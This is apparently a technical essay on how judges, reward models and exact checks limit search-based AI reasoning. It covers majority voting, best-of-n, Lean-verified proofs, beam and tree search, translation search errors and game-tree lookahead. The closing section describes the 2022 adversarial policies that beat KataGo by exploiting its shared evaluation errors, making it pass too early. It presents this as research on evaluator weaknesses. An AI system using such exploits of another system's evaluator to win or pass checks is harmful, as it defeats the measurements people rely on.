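Developers who rely on language models as judges can ask several and accept an answer if a majority approves. As with ensembles of reward models, this doesn't remove errors that the judges share. If most judges make the same mistake, a majority vote makes a likely error nearly certain.

Let T₁ and F₁ be the chances that a single judge accepts a right and a wrong answer, and Tₖ and Fₖ the same chances for a majority of k judges. The ceiling depends only on the ratio of false to true acceptances, so k judges lower it exactly when

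$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of sampled answers are right. Every judge accepts 90% of these, and no judge accepts the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% are each accepted by three quarters of judges, and 40% by one judge in twenty. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, and a very large panel accepts 60%. Both accept 90% of the right answers, so the ceiling (the share of accepted answers that are right) falls from 56% with one judge to 50% with the panel. If instead 60% of judges accept each right answer, the panel accepts all the right answers, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%, even though the panel still accepts more wrong answers than a single judge does.

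Iyengar looked for both patterns in existing data, in which eight language-model judges had assessed answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, replacing one judgment with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The increase for wrong answers is proportionally larger, so the condition holds. A third of the wrong answers had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges. However, the extra judgments did little harm. They lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling barely changed, and the measured success rate changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

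On GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, nine judgments reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and increased acceptance of right ones by 7%. The success rate rose by 1.2 points with 4 sampled answers and by 4.8 points with 64. Even there, when each judgment used as much of the budget as generating another answer, always asking for nine scored 3.8 points below the best division of the budget. Always asking for one scored 2.6 points below it.

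### Taking the top-scored candidate instead

If the check gives a score, the system can return the highest-scoring candidate (best-of-n) instead of any candidate that passes. The ceiling on accuracy is then the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range, which may be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers.

In the judging data, choosing answers by score improved accuracy on mathematics questions but lowered it on science questions. Iyengar used Weaver, a score that combines many weak evaluators. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, which contains science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% using a single judge's verdict.

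For software agents, choosing the attempt with the highest score worked better than using any fixed passing mark. The data covered 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified, with 22 attempts at each, and a language model scored each attempt by estimating the probability that it was correct. With a single attempt, rejecting scores below 0.5 reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system discarded correct repairs and had no other attempts to use instead. With 16 attempts, choosing the highest-scoring one beat the best of three passing marks by 4.4 percentage points.

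Because the best policy differed by task, Iyengar recommends measuring the base model and the check on a small set of problems with known answers. His planner did this, usually with 32 samples per problem. On new problems of the same kind, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule he compared, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

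### Checks that accept no wrong answers

If f = 0, the ceiling is 100% for any problem the base model can solve at all, and rejecting some right answers only slows the search. Suppose a base model finds a valid answer once in 10,000 tries, and the check accepts every valid answer. If the check also rejects every wrong answer, about 30,000 samples give a 95% chance of success. If it accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, the success rate can never exceed about 9%.

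Mathematics has such checks, and in 2026 AI systems used the advantage to settle several famous problems. One was the Jacobian conjecture. It concerns maps whose coordinates are polynomials, and their Jacobian determinant, which measures how a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has an inverse that is also made of polynomials. With the help of Anthropic's model Fable, researchers found a counterexample in three dimensions:

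$$\begin{aligned}F(x,y,z)=\big(&(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\ &y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\ &2x-3x^2y-x^3z\big)\end{aligned}$$

The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the point (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can confirm this with a short calculation, no matter how many maps failed before this one.

An exact check doesn't make good candidates more common. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, points out that for a degree-seven map in three variables, 1,329 coefficients of the Jacobian determinant have to vanish, while a polynomial of that degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks brute force would be highly unlikely to find such a map. The search succeeded because the model generated far better candidates than blind enumeration would.

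Most theorems need a longer argument than one calculation. For these, mathematicians can write the proof in the language of Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis this way. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis said that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some fixed c above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, OpenAI's algorithm has a running time of

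$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

times a polynomial factor. Divided by n, the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, so no such c exists. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens.

Exact checks are most valuable when a system fails often. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, some with Lean proofs. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) adds that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, which implies more than 3,300 failures. If a check had accepted a false proof for one in ten of those, there would have been about 330 false solutions alongside the 372 real ones.

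### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but someone still has to compare that statement with the intended one. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the formal statement still correctly expresses the intended result, since the weaker bound also refutes the hypothesis. For Anthropic's proof, AI models did the comparison. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper as saying that other instances of the same models reviewed the Lean proof, and that no mechanical check matched it to the printed one. Those reviewers could share a blind spot, as the judges on MATH-500 did. If they made an error, the Lean proof would still be valid, but it might prove something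 other than the printed theorem.

Writing the formal version can also take a lot of work. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a short classical proof about randomized algorithms. Claude could formalize the main argument without much trouble, though Lean required handling short inputs separately because an inequality in the argument fails for them. The hard part was proving that a computer can carry out a few simple operations on strings of bits in a reasonable time, a step too obvious to mention on paper. A Lean proof of that step needs a precise definition of a computer, and each such definition is another place where the formal statement can differ from the intended one.

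A correct result may still not give someone what they want. Szeider calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the paper's bound tries every assignment unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. This doesn't matter to a theorist asking whether the hypothesis is true. But an engineer who wanted a faster 3-SAT solver and scored candidates by their proven growth rate would get a top-scoring program that is no faster than exhaustive search on any input they could run. As with the Lego robot that flipped its block, the mistake would be in the choice of objective rather than in the measurement.

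## Tree and beam search guided by scores for partial solutions

Best-of-n scores only finished solutions, so an evaluator's errors can affect only the final choice. Beam search and most forms of tree search also score partial solutions to decide which to continue. This can greatly improve results. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each step correct half the time. Only one complete solution in 1,024 is correct, so a batch of eight has less than a 1% chance of containing one. With an evaluator that identifies every correct step, a system could instead write eight candidates for each step and continue from a correct one. It would write the same 80 steps in total but reach the answer 96% of the time.

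The drawback is that the evaluator now makes ten decisions instead of one, and the search may be unable to recover from a mistake in any of them. If the system has a 5% chance at each step of dropping every partial solution that could still lead to a correct answer, the chance that it does so within 20 steps is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. To hold the total to 5%, the chance per step would have to be about 0.26%.

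### Wider beams made translations worse

This problem appeared in machine translation years before anyone used beam search for reasoning steps. A neural translation system writes a sentence word by word and gives each word a probability. The product of these probabilities is the translation's score, so the base model is also the evaluator. Beam search keeps the highest-scoring partial translations after each word. *BLEU*, the usual measure of quality, scores the result from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human translation. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows that BLEU peaked at a beam width of 10 for one English–German system. With wider beams, the translations became too short.

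Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, examined the limit of this trend by finding the highest-scoring translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Exact search is feasible because each added word multiplies a partial translation's score by a number below 1, so the score can only fall. Their program can therefore safely drop any partial translation that already scores below the best complete one found so far.

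| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Top-scoring translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path, likeliest word each time | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the model's highest-scoring output was an empty translation, and ordinary beam search worked well only because it failed to find the empty translation.

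Much of this happens because a translation's score is the product of its word probabilities, so each added word lowers it. If a model gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 0.6, the whole translation scores about 0.00004. If the model also gives a probability of 0.0001 to ending the sentence before the first word, the empty translation scores higher. A good ten-word translation with the same probability per word scores 0.006, well above the empty one. This fits Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that the top-scoring translation was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens (words or parts of words). A narrow beam usually drops the empty translation at once, because many first words are far more likely than an immediate end.

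A perfect model would give the empty translation almost no probability, and researchers have proposed several reasons why real models give it too much. Murray and Chiang argued that training a model to predict one word at a time makes it hard to reserve enough probability for all the longer translations. Others point to poor calibration or noisy training data.

Forbidding translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence didn't solve the problem, because many of the new top-scoring translations were only slightly longer than the minimum. A common correction divides the logarithm of the score by the length. The researchers could test this on roughly half of the sentences, where it raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, still below the 37.0 of beam search with a beam of 10 and no correction. More search did help when the researchers used information from outside the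 model to remove the bias toward short translations. When they gave exact search the length of the human translation, it scored 37.9.

### The same beam search with two evaluators

A reasoning system can also use the base model's own confidence as its score. Dalal and colleagues compared this with a trained process reward model by running the same beam search with each on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. They based the confidence score on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to the model, averaged over its tokens. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly without selection (width 1) and at width 4, where the system chooses among up to 16 candidates per step.

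| Base model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The process reward model helped every base model. The two declines under perplexity are less certain, since each is about 1.5 standard errors or less. The experiment does not show where the process reward model would stop helping, because a single subject at width 4 already took about a week on one processor.

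Dalal and colleagues also derive a maximum useful number of candidates. They assume that one candidate is correct, that its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and that every score has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The best wrong candidate's expected score roughly catches up with the correct one's when the number of candidates reaches

$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

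This is about 3 candidates when Δ equals σ, 16 when Δ is 2.33σ and 91 when Δ is 3σ. Small improvements in the evaluator therefore raise this number quickly.

The paper concludes that search beyond this number makes results worse, but its assumptions don't imply this. If the scores are independent and equally noisy, selecting by score can't do worse on average than picking at random. Results can get worse only if the errors depend on the content of the candidates, as they do in translation. The practical advice still holds. An operator can compare widths 1 and 2 on a small set of problems and check how often the top scores are nearly tied. With perplexity as the score on biology questions, the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of selections, and in one case a wrong path beat the correct one by 0.009.

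### When independent samples overtake guided search

Trained evaluators also have limits. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with drawing the same number of complete solutions independently. The base models were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, tested on GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. The evaluators were a value model, which here estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and a process reward model. The search kept b partial solutions, wrote eight continuations of each, and finished with b complete solutions.

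These results measure coverage, not the accuracy of one returned answer. On GSM8K, search guided by the process reward model led independent sampling by more than 20 percentage points with a single solution. Independent sampling was ahead at 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, search with 32 solutions trailed independent sampling by about 20 points when guided by the value model and by nearly 30 when guided by the process reward model.

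The deficit was larger on harder problems and on problems unlike those in the training data. The table shows the difference in coverage between search and independent sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. For each of the last two rows, the researchers left problems of that level out of the training data.

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
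|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

This reversal can occur even when the evaluator is much better than chance. Suppose 30% of first steps are sound, and the first step the evaluator scores highest is sound 80% of the time. If the system draws one solution, its first step is sound 80% of the time with search and 30% with independent sampling. If the system draws 32 solutions and search continues all of them from the highest-scoring step, search still has a sound first step only 80% of the time, while 32 independent solutions almost always include one. Real beams keep more variety than this, but solutions that share early steps also share the errors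 in them.

Coverage is the right measure when an exact check picks the final answer, as in formal proof. Without such a check, a system that must return one answer can't use all the coverage that independent sampling provides, because an imperfect evaluator has to choose among the 32 solutions. The results therefore don't show that guided search returns worse single answers. But the comparison favors search in another respect, because search generated about eight times as many steps for the same number of finished solutions.

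To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues had the base model complete each partial solution several times, and counted that partial solution as viable if any attempt reached the right answer. They attributed 77% to 89% of failed searches guided by the value model to selection, meaning that the system had viable candidates at some step and dropped them all. In the rest, the base model produced no viable candidate at some step.

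They then tried relying less on the scores. The system drew 8 of the 64 candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores, instead of keeping the top 8. This kept a viable candidate more often on every benchmark. On the harder benchmarks, the mildest preference for high scores did at least as well as the strongest. At the mildest setting, a candidate with an estimated 100% chance of success was only about 10% more likely to be drawn than one with an estimated 0%. On unfamiliar problems, this nearly random selection kept a viable candidate about 11 percentage points more often than taking the evaluator's top 8. One likely reason is that the top 8 often resemble one another. The measurements cover single selection steps, so they don't show how much the final results would improve.

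### Scores far from the answer

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) measured the accuracy of a single returned answer in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with a process reward model made for it, on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. Neither search method differed significantly from best-of-8, although tree search methods generated considerably more text. Greedy best-first search, which always continues the highest-scored partial solution anywhere in the tree, reached only 46%.

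Maximizing the step scores more thoroughly didn't help either. A search that kept the best of 20 candidates at each step reached 71.2%, against 71.6% with the best of 6. Two versions of a new method, which keeps sampling next steps until the expected improvement in score no longer justifies another sample, reached 70.5% and 71.4%.

The correlation between the evaluator's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of that drop would occur even with a perfect evaluator, because a solution that is going well can still go wrong later. A better sign of evaluator error is that 79.8% of problems had a correct answer among the eight samples, about seven percentage points more than best-of-8 solved. The correlation was also lower on problem types outside the evaluator's training data.

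This may explain why Monte Carlo tree search did much better than greedy best-first search. In this experiment, Monte Carlo tree search used only the scores of finished solutions and averaged them back up the tree. Yu and colleagues found something similar when they completed each partial solution once and scored the result. Selecting by that score alone kept viable candidates more often than selecting by the unfinished solution's score or by any mixture of the two that they tried.

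### How the risk builds up over steps

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) gives a lower bound on how often a noisy evaluator leads search into a dead end. It models each score as the sum of the true value, a bounded bias and Gaussian noise. The noise is independent across candidates and has the same standard deviation σ for every candidate at a given step. Neither σ nor the bound on the bias grows as the solution gets longer.

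Suppose the candidates at one step include $N_+$ viable and $N_-$ non-viable partial solutions, and the system keeps only the top-scored one. Let Γ be the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one before noise. Then for any number a,

$$\Pr(\text{the winner is non-viable}) \;\ge\; \Phi(a)^{N_+}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(a+\frac{\Gamma}{\sigma}\right)^{N_-}\right]$$

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a. The first factor is the chance that no viable candidate gets noise above aσ. The factor in brackets is the chance that at least one non-viable candidate gets enough noise to pass that level and overcome the lead as well. When both happen, a non-viable candidate must win.

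With one viable candidate among 16 and a lead equal to σ, the best choice of *a* gives a lower bound of 49% on the failure rate. If the system adds 48 candidates and all are dead ends, the bound rises to 72%. If viable candidates grow in proportion, to 4 among 64, it falls to about 38%. Whether adding candidates helps or hurts thus depends on whether the base model can find more viable ones. Keeping several partial solutions also helps, since a search that keeps four fails only when four dead ends outscore every viable candidate. In the example with 16 candidates, that lowers the bound from 49% to about 23%.

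The second part of the theory multiplies the chances of surviving each step, as in the calculation with 5% over 20 steps. The total risk grows with depth because every further step is another chance to lose the last viable path. The noise doesn't grow with depth, so the assumptions don't imply the abstract's claim that dead ends are more likely to get misleadingly high scores deeper in a solution. The theorem also doesn't show that guidance is worse than no guidance. Without the bias term, the top-scored candidate is at least as likely to be viable as one picked at random, for the same reason as in the analysis by Dalal and colleagues.

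### Keeping partial solutions that differ

Joo and Klabjan's remedy, *maximin search*, addresses errors that similar candidates share. If an evaluator overrates one partial solution, it probably also overrates a close copy, so a beam full of copies can fail all at once. Maximin search chooses the set of partial solutions with the largest value of

$$\sum_i s_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}}$$

where the sums run over the chosen set, $s_i$ is a candidate's score, and $K_{ij}$ measures the similarity of two candidates, from near 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for identical ones. B sets how much error to guard against. If the evaluator's error varies smoothly between similar candidates, with B limiting its overall size, the second term is exactly the largest total error that the chosen set could have. The method therefore maximizes the worst-case total value, which gives it its name.

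Suppose the system can keep two of three candidates. The first two are identical in substance and score 0.80 and 0.79, and the third is unrelated and scores 0.70. Ordinary beam search keeps the two copies. With B = 0.3, the copies are worth 1.59 − 0.60 = 0.99, while the first and third are worth 1.50 − 0.42 = 1.08, so maximin search keeps the first and third. With B = 0.1, it would keep the copies. In the experiments, the program set B at each step from how much the scores varied within each partial solution, and measured similarity with the reward model's internal features.

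Joo and Klabjan tested two small base models on four mathematics benchmarks, with budgets of 16 and 64 solutions. Maximin search was best or tied for best in 14 of the 16 combinations, with almost no extra computation. They report an average relative gain of 17% to 35% over ordinary beam search with the same reward model, but the accuracies in their table give a smaller range of about 3% to 28%. Much of the gain comes from two contests of 30 problems each, where the models solved so few problems that one more success is a large relative change. On the two bigger benchmarks, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +4.4 percentage points. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a budget of 64, maximin search solved 78.8% of MATH-500, ordinary beam search 76.6% and best-of-n 76.8%.

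Another test added noise to the scores on 100 problems. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. This supports the idea that variety protects against evaluator error, but the noise was independent across candidates, while the method's theory covers errors that candidates share.

### Random backtracking

Mistakes do less harm when a system can return to an earlier step. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) prove that a suitable form of random backtracking keeps small evaluator errors from building up. Their goal is to sample each answer with probability proportional to its probability under the base model times its true score, rather than to find the highest-scoring answer. When answers are either right or wrong, this means sampling only right answers, in the same relative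 proportions as the base model.

One example shows how sampling without backtracking drifts from the intended distribution. A base model writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, and a string is correct if it contains no *c*. If the evaluator overrates every partial string that ends in *a* by 10%, a system that samples each letter in proportion to the scores picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a string of 10,000 letters, that is about 5,240 *a*'s, whereas a correct sampler would almost never exceed 5,200. Every string is still correct, but the distribution of strings is almost entirely different from the intended one.

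Their algorithm, VGB, is a random walk on the tree of partial answers. At each move it does the following:

1. With probability one half, it stays where it is.
2. Otherwise, it gives each possible next step a weight equal to its base-model probability times the evaluator's score for the extended answer.
3. It gives the option of removing the last step a weight equal to the score of the current partial answer.
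4. It picks one of these options with probability proportional to its weight.

If the current partial answer scores 0.2, and two equally likely next steps lead to scores of 0.3 and 0.1, the weights are 0.15 and 0.05 for going forward and 0.2 for going back, so the walk goes back half the time. If the evaluator had overrated the current partial answer at 0.8, the walk would go back 80% of the time.

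When a walk can backtrack, an inflated score for a partial answer makes it enter that answer too often but also leave it too often. In the long run, these errors cancel and don't affect the proportions of finished answers, provided that the scores of finished answers are exact. Backtracking can also help when scores arrive late. If the evaluator reacts to each step only after the next one, a forward-only sampler gets no guidance, but a walk that can backtrack can undo the bad step.

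The strongest guarantee requires every score for a partial answer to be within a fixed factor of the true value, so it doesn't hold if the evaluator gives a viable partial answer a score of zero. A weaker guarantee requires the scores to be accurate only on average, but severe underestimates can still violate that condition. The walk is also slower than forward-only sampling. For answers with H steps, it needs about H³ moves to produce a finished one, or H² with a modification. At 100 steps, that is a million or 10,000 moves, up to constants, compared with 100 for forward-only sampling.

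The experiments were small and mostly measured the mix of answers rather than success on hard problems. In a task that involved completing strings of matched brackets, no tested setting of either of two standard methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. When writing test cases for a Python function, VGB produced a more accurate range of lengths than forward-only sampling did, and the two were about equally accurate on the range of data types. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits mostly require extra computation.

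### Where tree search beats best-of-n

Other experiments clearly favor tree search. In *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that tree search tends to spend its budget on the first few steps, because the number of branches multiplies with depth. Their width-limited tree search holds at most W partial solutions at each depth. Once a depth is full, the system can continue only partial solutions at that depth or deeper. This pushes the search forward but still lets it switch to a neglected branch.

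With up to 16 finished solutions per problem, this method beat best-of-n by an average of about 7 to 8 percentage points for each of three base models. The tasks included mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. For the two Qwen3 models, it also generated less text than best-of-n. Ordinary beam search and Monte Carlo tree search also beat best-of-n, by about 2 to 4 points, but Monte Carlo tree search generated roughly three to four times as much text.

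These results conflict with those of Cinquin and colleagues, which may be partly because the base models differed. Cinquin and colleagues used a specialized mathematics model that already solved most of the problems, so even a perfect choice among its eight samples would have added only seven points. The models in the newer study solved between 25% and 40% of their problems at the first attempt, so search had more room to improve the results.

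Much of the new method's advantage comes from trying varied approaches. After finishing a solution, the system deletes the other partial solutions that began the same way, which makes room for different ones. With Qwen3-14B, best-of-n averaged 38.8%, the width limit alone 41.7%, and the width limit with deletion 44.9%. Stopping early when several finished answers agreed raised the average to 45.7%. Backtracking also seems to help. In 10 of 60 successful runs on one mathematics contest and 9 of 51 on another, the system finished a wrong solution before going back and finding a correct one.

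The evaluator's quality still matters more than the search method. Xu and colleagues repeated the Llama 3.1 8B experiment with Llama judging its own steps instead of the specialized reward model. Without search, Llama averaged 39.6%.

| Method | Specialized reward model | Llama as its own judge |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 54.3% | 40.2% |
| Beam search | 56.9% | 42.5% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 56.1% | 42.1% |
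| Q* (an efficient tree search) | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| Width-limited tree search | 62.4% | 45.1% |

With the weak judge, best-of-n was barely better than a single attempt. Width-limited search still came first, but scored much lower than best-of-n had with the better evaluator. Q* fell from second to fourth among these five methods, so a ranking of search methods made with one evaluator may not hold for another.

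Better evaluators are possible without much more data. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained ThinkPRM, which writes out its reasoning about each step before judging it. They used about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of the number used for a conventional process reward model built on the same base model. In beam search on 100 problems from MATH-500, the smallest ThinkPRM beat that conventional model by about 5 percentage points. With 16 beams, it beat the best publicly available reward model they tested by more than 7 points, and averaging four separate judgments of each step added more than 5 points.

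ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics, but it also did better than the conventional model in best-of-n tests on physics questions and programming, by 8 and 4.5 points. On physics, the conventional model's accuracy dropped substantially at 32 samples. Two weaknesses of ThinkPRM matter especially for guided search. Its scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, which makes the top candidates hard to rank. And once it marks one step incorrect, it is more likely to mark the following steps incorrect too. If the first mark was a mistake, a sound solution will probably keep scoring badly, and a beam search will drop it.

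## When looking further ahead corrects the evaluator and when it does not

In the mathematics experiments above, scores for finished solutions guided search better than scores for unfinished ones. Lookahead can offer a similar advantage in any search, because it replaces an estimate of the current position with information from later positions. The value of that information depends on where the lookahead ends. It may reach the real result of a game, stop at a position that the evaluator must still estimate, or end in a state predicted by a learned simulator.

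### Search that reaches a real result

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, and its successor AlphaZero learn by playing against themselves. A neural network takes a board position and produces a probability p for each legal move and an estimate v of who will win. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 iterations of Monte Carlo tree search before each move. The search uses v as the result of an iteration that stops at an unfinished position, but uses the exact result under the rules if the iteration reaches the end of the game.

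For every position in a finished game, the program stores π, the shares of search visits that each move received, and z, the final result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss). Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training then minimizes

$$(z-v)^2 \;-\; \pi^{\top}\log p$$

The first term moves the estimate toward the real result. The second moves the network's probabilities toward the choices search made, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains.

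Suppose the network gives v = 0.8 to a position in which the player will lose within three moves. Search from that position reaches the end, finds the loss and shifts its visits to other moves. If the program loses anyway, the squared error is 3.24, and training lowers the estimate. After that, searches that start a few moves earlier in the game end in positions that the network judges more accurately, so the corrections spread backward from the end of the game.

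KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses the same loop. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that a game gives plenty of feedback on individual moves but only one final result, so KataGo learns to estimate the winner more slowly than it learns to choose moves. KataGo is efficient partly because it rebalances the two by playing more games and learning moves from fewer turns in each.

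Search makes such a network much stronger. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a program that played from its move probabilities alone had an Elo rating of 1,658. With 100,000 searches per move, it reached 3,251. The last tenfold increase in search added 137 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 69% against the same program with a tenth of the search. Ten times as much search didn't make up for a weaker network, however. A much smaller network, trained to imitate the full one, reached 2,873 at 100,000 searches, while the full network reached about 3,114 at 10,000.

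*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) found that when AlphaZero programs play the board game Hex, a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the games. The paper compares this to a contest in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins, which is best-of-n with an exact score. A player with twice as many draws wins that contest two thirds of the time. The paper also found that search during play can replace some of the training at a predictable rate. It suggests that search during play needs less compute than training because it has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network on all of them.

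Real results correct the network only on positions that come up in its games, though. If neither side ever steers toward a certain kind of position, the network can keep misjudging it even as it gets stronger overall.

### When search stops at an estimate

Search cannot find exact results for most positions in a large game. Wu says that researchers have rigorously solved Go on a 5×5 board and possibly on 5×6. For 9×9, he spent a few months training a specialized KataGo network and used it to build a book of openings, but many side lines in the book still show a winning chance of about 70%. A solved position would have a known result, so these figures are estimates from the positions where the search stopped.

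Traditional chess programs also end their searches with estimates. They use *minimax*, which looks a set number of moves ahead, scores the positions there with a heuristic and works backward, taking the highest score where the program is to move and the lowest where the opponent is. Around 1980, Nau, Beal and Pearl found games in which minimax chooses worse moves the deeper it searches. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reviews this work and describes synthetic games in which Monte Carlo tree search has the same problem.

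*Game-tree pathology* comes from the same selection effect as the optimizer's curse. Suppose a player must choose between two lost positions, and the heuristic has a 10% chance of scoring each as won. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is scored as won is $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$, and minimax passes that false win up the tree. With 30 lost positions, the chance is 96%.

The opponent's turns can cancel some of these errors, because minimax takes the lowest score there. Whether errors grow or shrink overall depends on how many moves preserve a win. Take a game with two moves in every position, where a won position has exactly one winning move. Let a be the chance of misreading a won position as lost, and c the chance of misreading a lost position as won, each from the viewpoint of the player to move. One level higher in the tree, the chances are

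$$a' = c\,(1-a), \qquad c' = 1-(1-a)^2$$

A won position looks lost only if the search evaluates the winning move incorrectly and the losing move correctly. A lost position looks won if the search evaluates either move incorrectly. The table compares this game with one in which both moves from a won position win. In both games, the heuristic applied at the bottom of the search is wrong 10% of the time.

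| Levels of search | One winning move: won read as lost | One winning move: lost read as won | Two winning moves: won read as lost | Two winning moves: lost read as won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 17% | 17% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 27% | 26% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 38% | 35% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

In the first game, the search becomes less informative with each added level, until it gives no information about who is winning. In the second, all positions at the same depth have the same result, so a deeper search in effect measures one quantity many times, and the independent errors cancel.

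Chess lies between these extremes, usually closer to the favorable one. In 2010, Nau and colleagues traced pathology to three properties of a game and its heuristic. It is worst when each position offers many moves, when neighboring positions have unrelated values, and when the heuristic can give only a few different scores. Chess offers many moves, but neighboring positions usually have related values, and chess heuristics can give many different scores. *Research Re* (2024) likewise notes that deeper minimax search works poorly unless the values of a position and its successors are strongly correlated, and cites several studies that link deeper search to better play.

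Deeper search also gets past positions where the heuristic is unreliable. If a search stops halfway through a queen trade, a count of the pieces shows one side a queen ahead, but one move deeper the count is even again. However, Nau and colleagues found that certain subgames of chess, and some variants of the board game Kalah, can be pathological, meaning that deeper search leads to worse decisions.

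### The attacks on KataGo

Those calculations assume independent errors. If the evaluator makes the same mistake on many similar positions, the similarity that helps in chess hurts instead, because looking further ahead mostly finds more positions with the same mistake.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues searched for such mistakes in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by training a second program, the *adversary*, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary had no access to the weights of KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position, and it did so in its own tree search to predict KataGo's replies. It trained only on its own moves in these games, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

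The first adversary trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. This adversary then lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo with a fixed rule that stopped it from passing while a pass could still affect the outcome.

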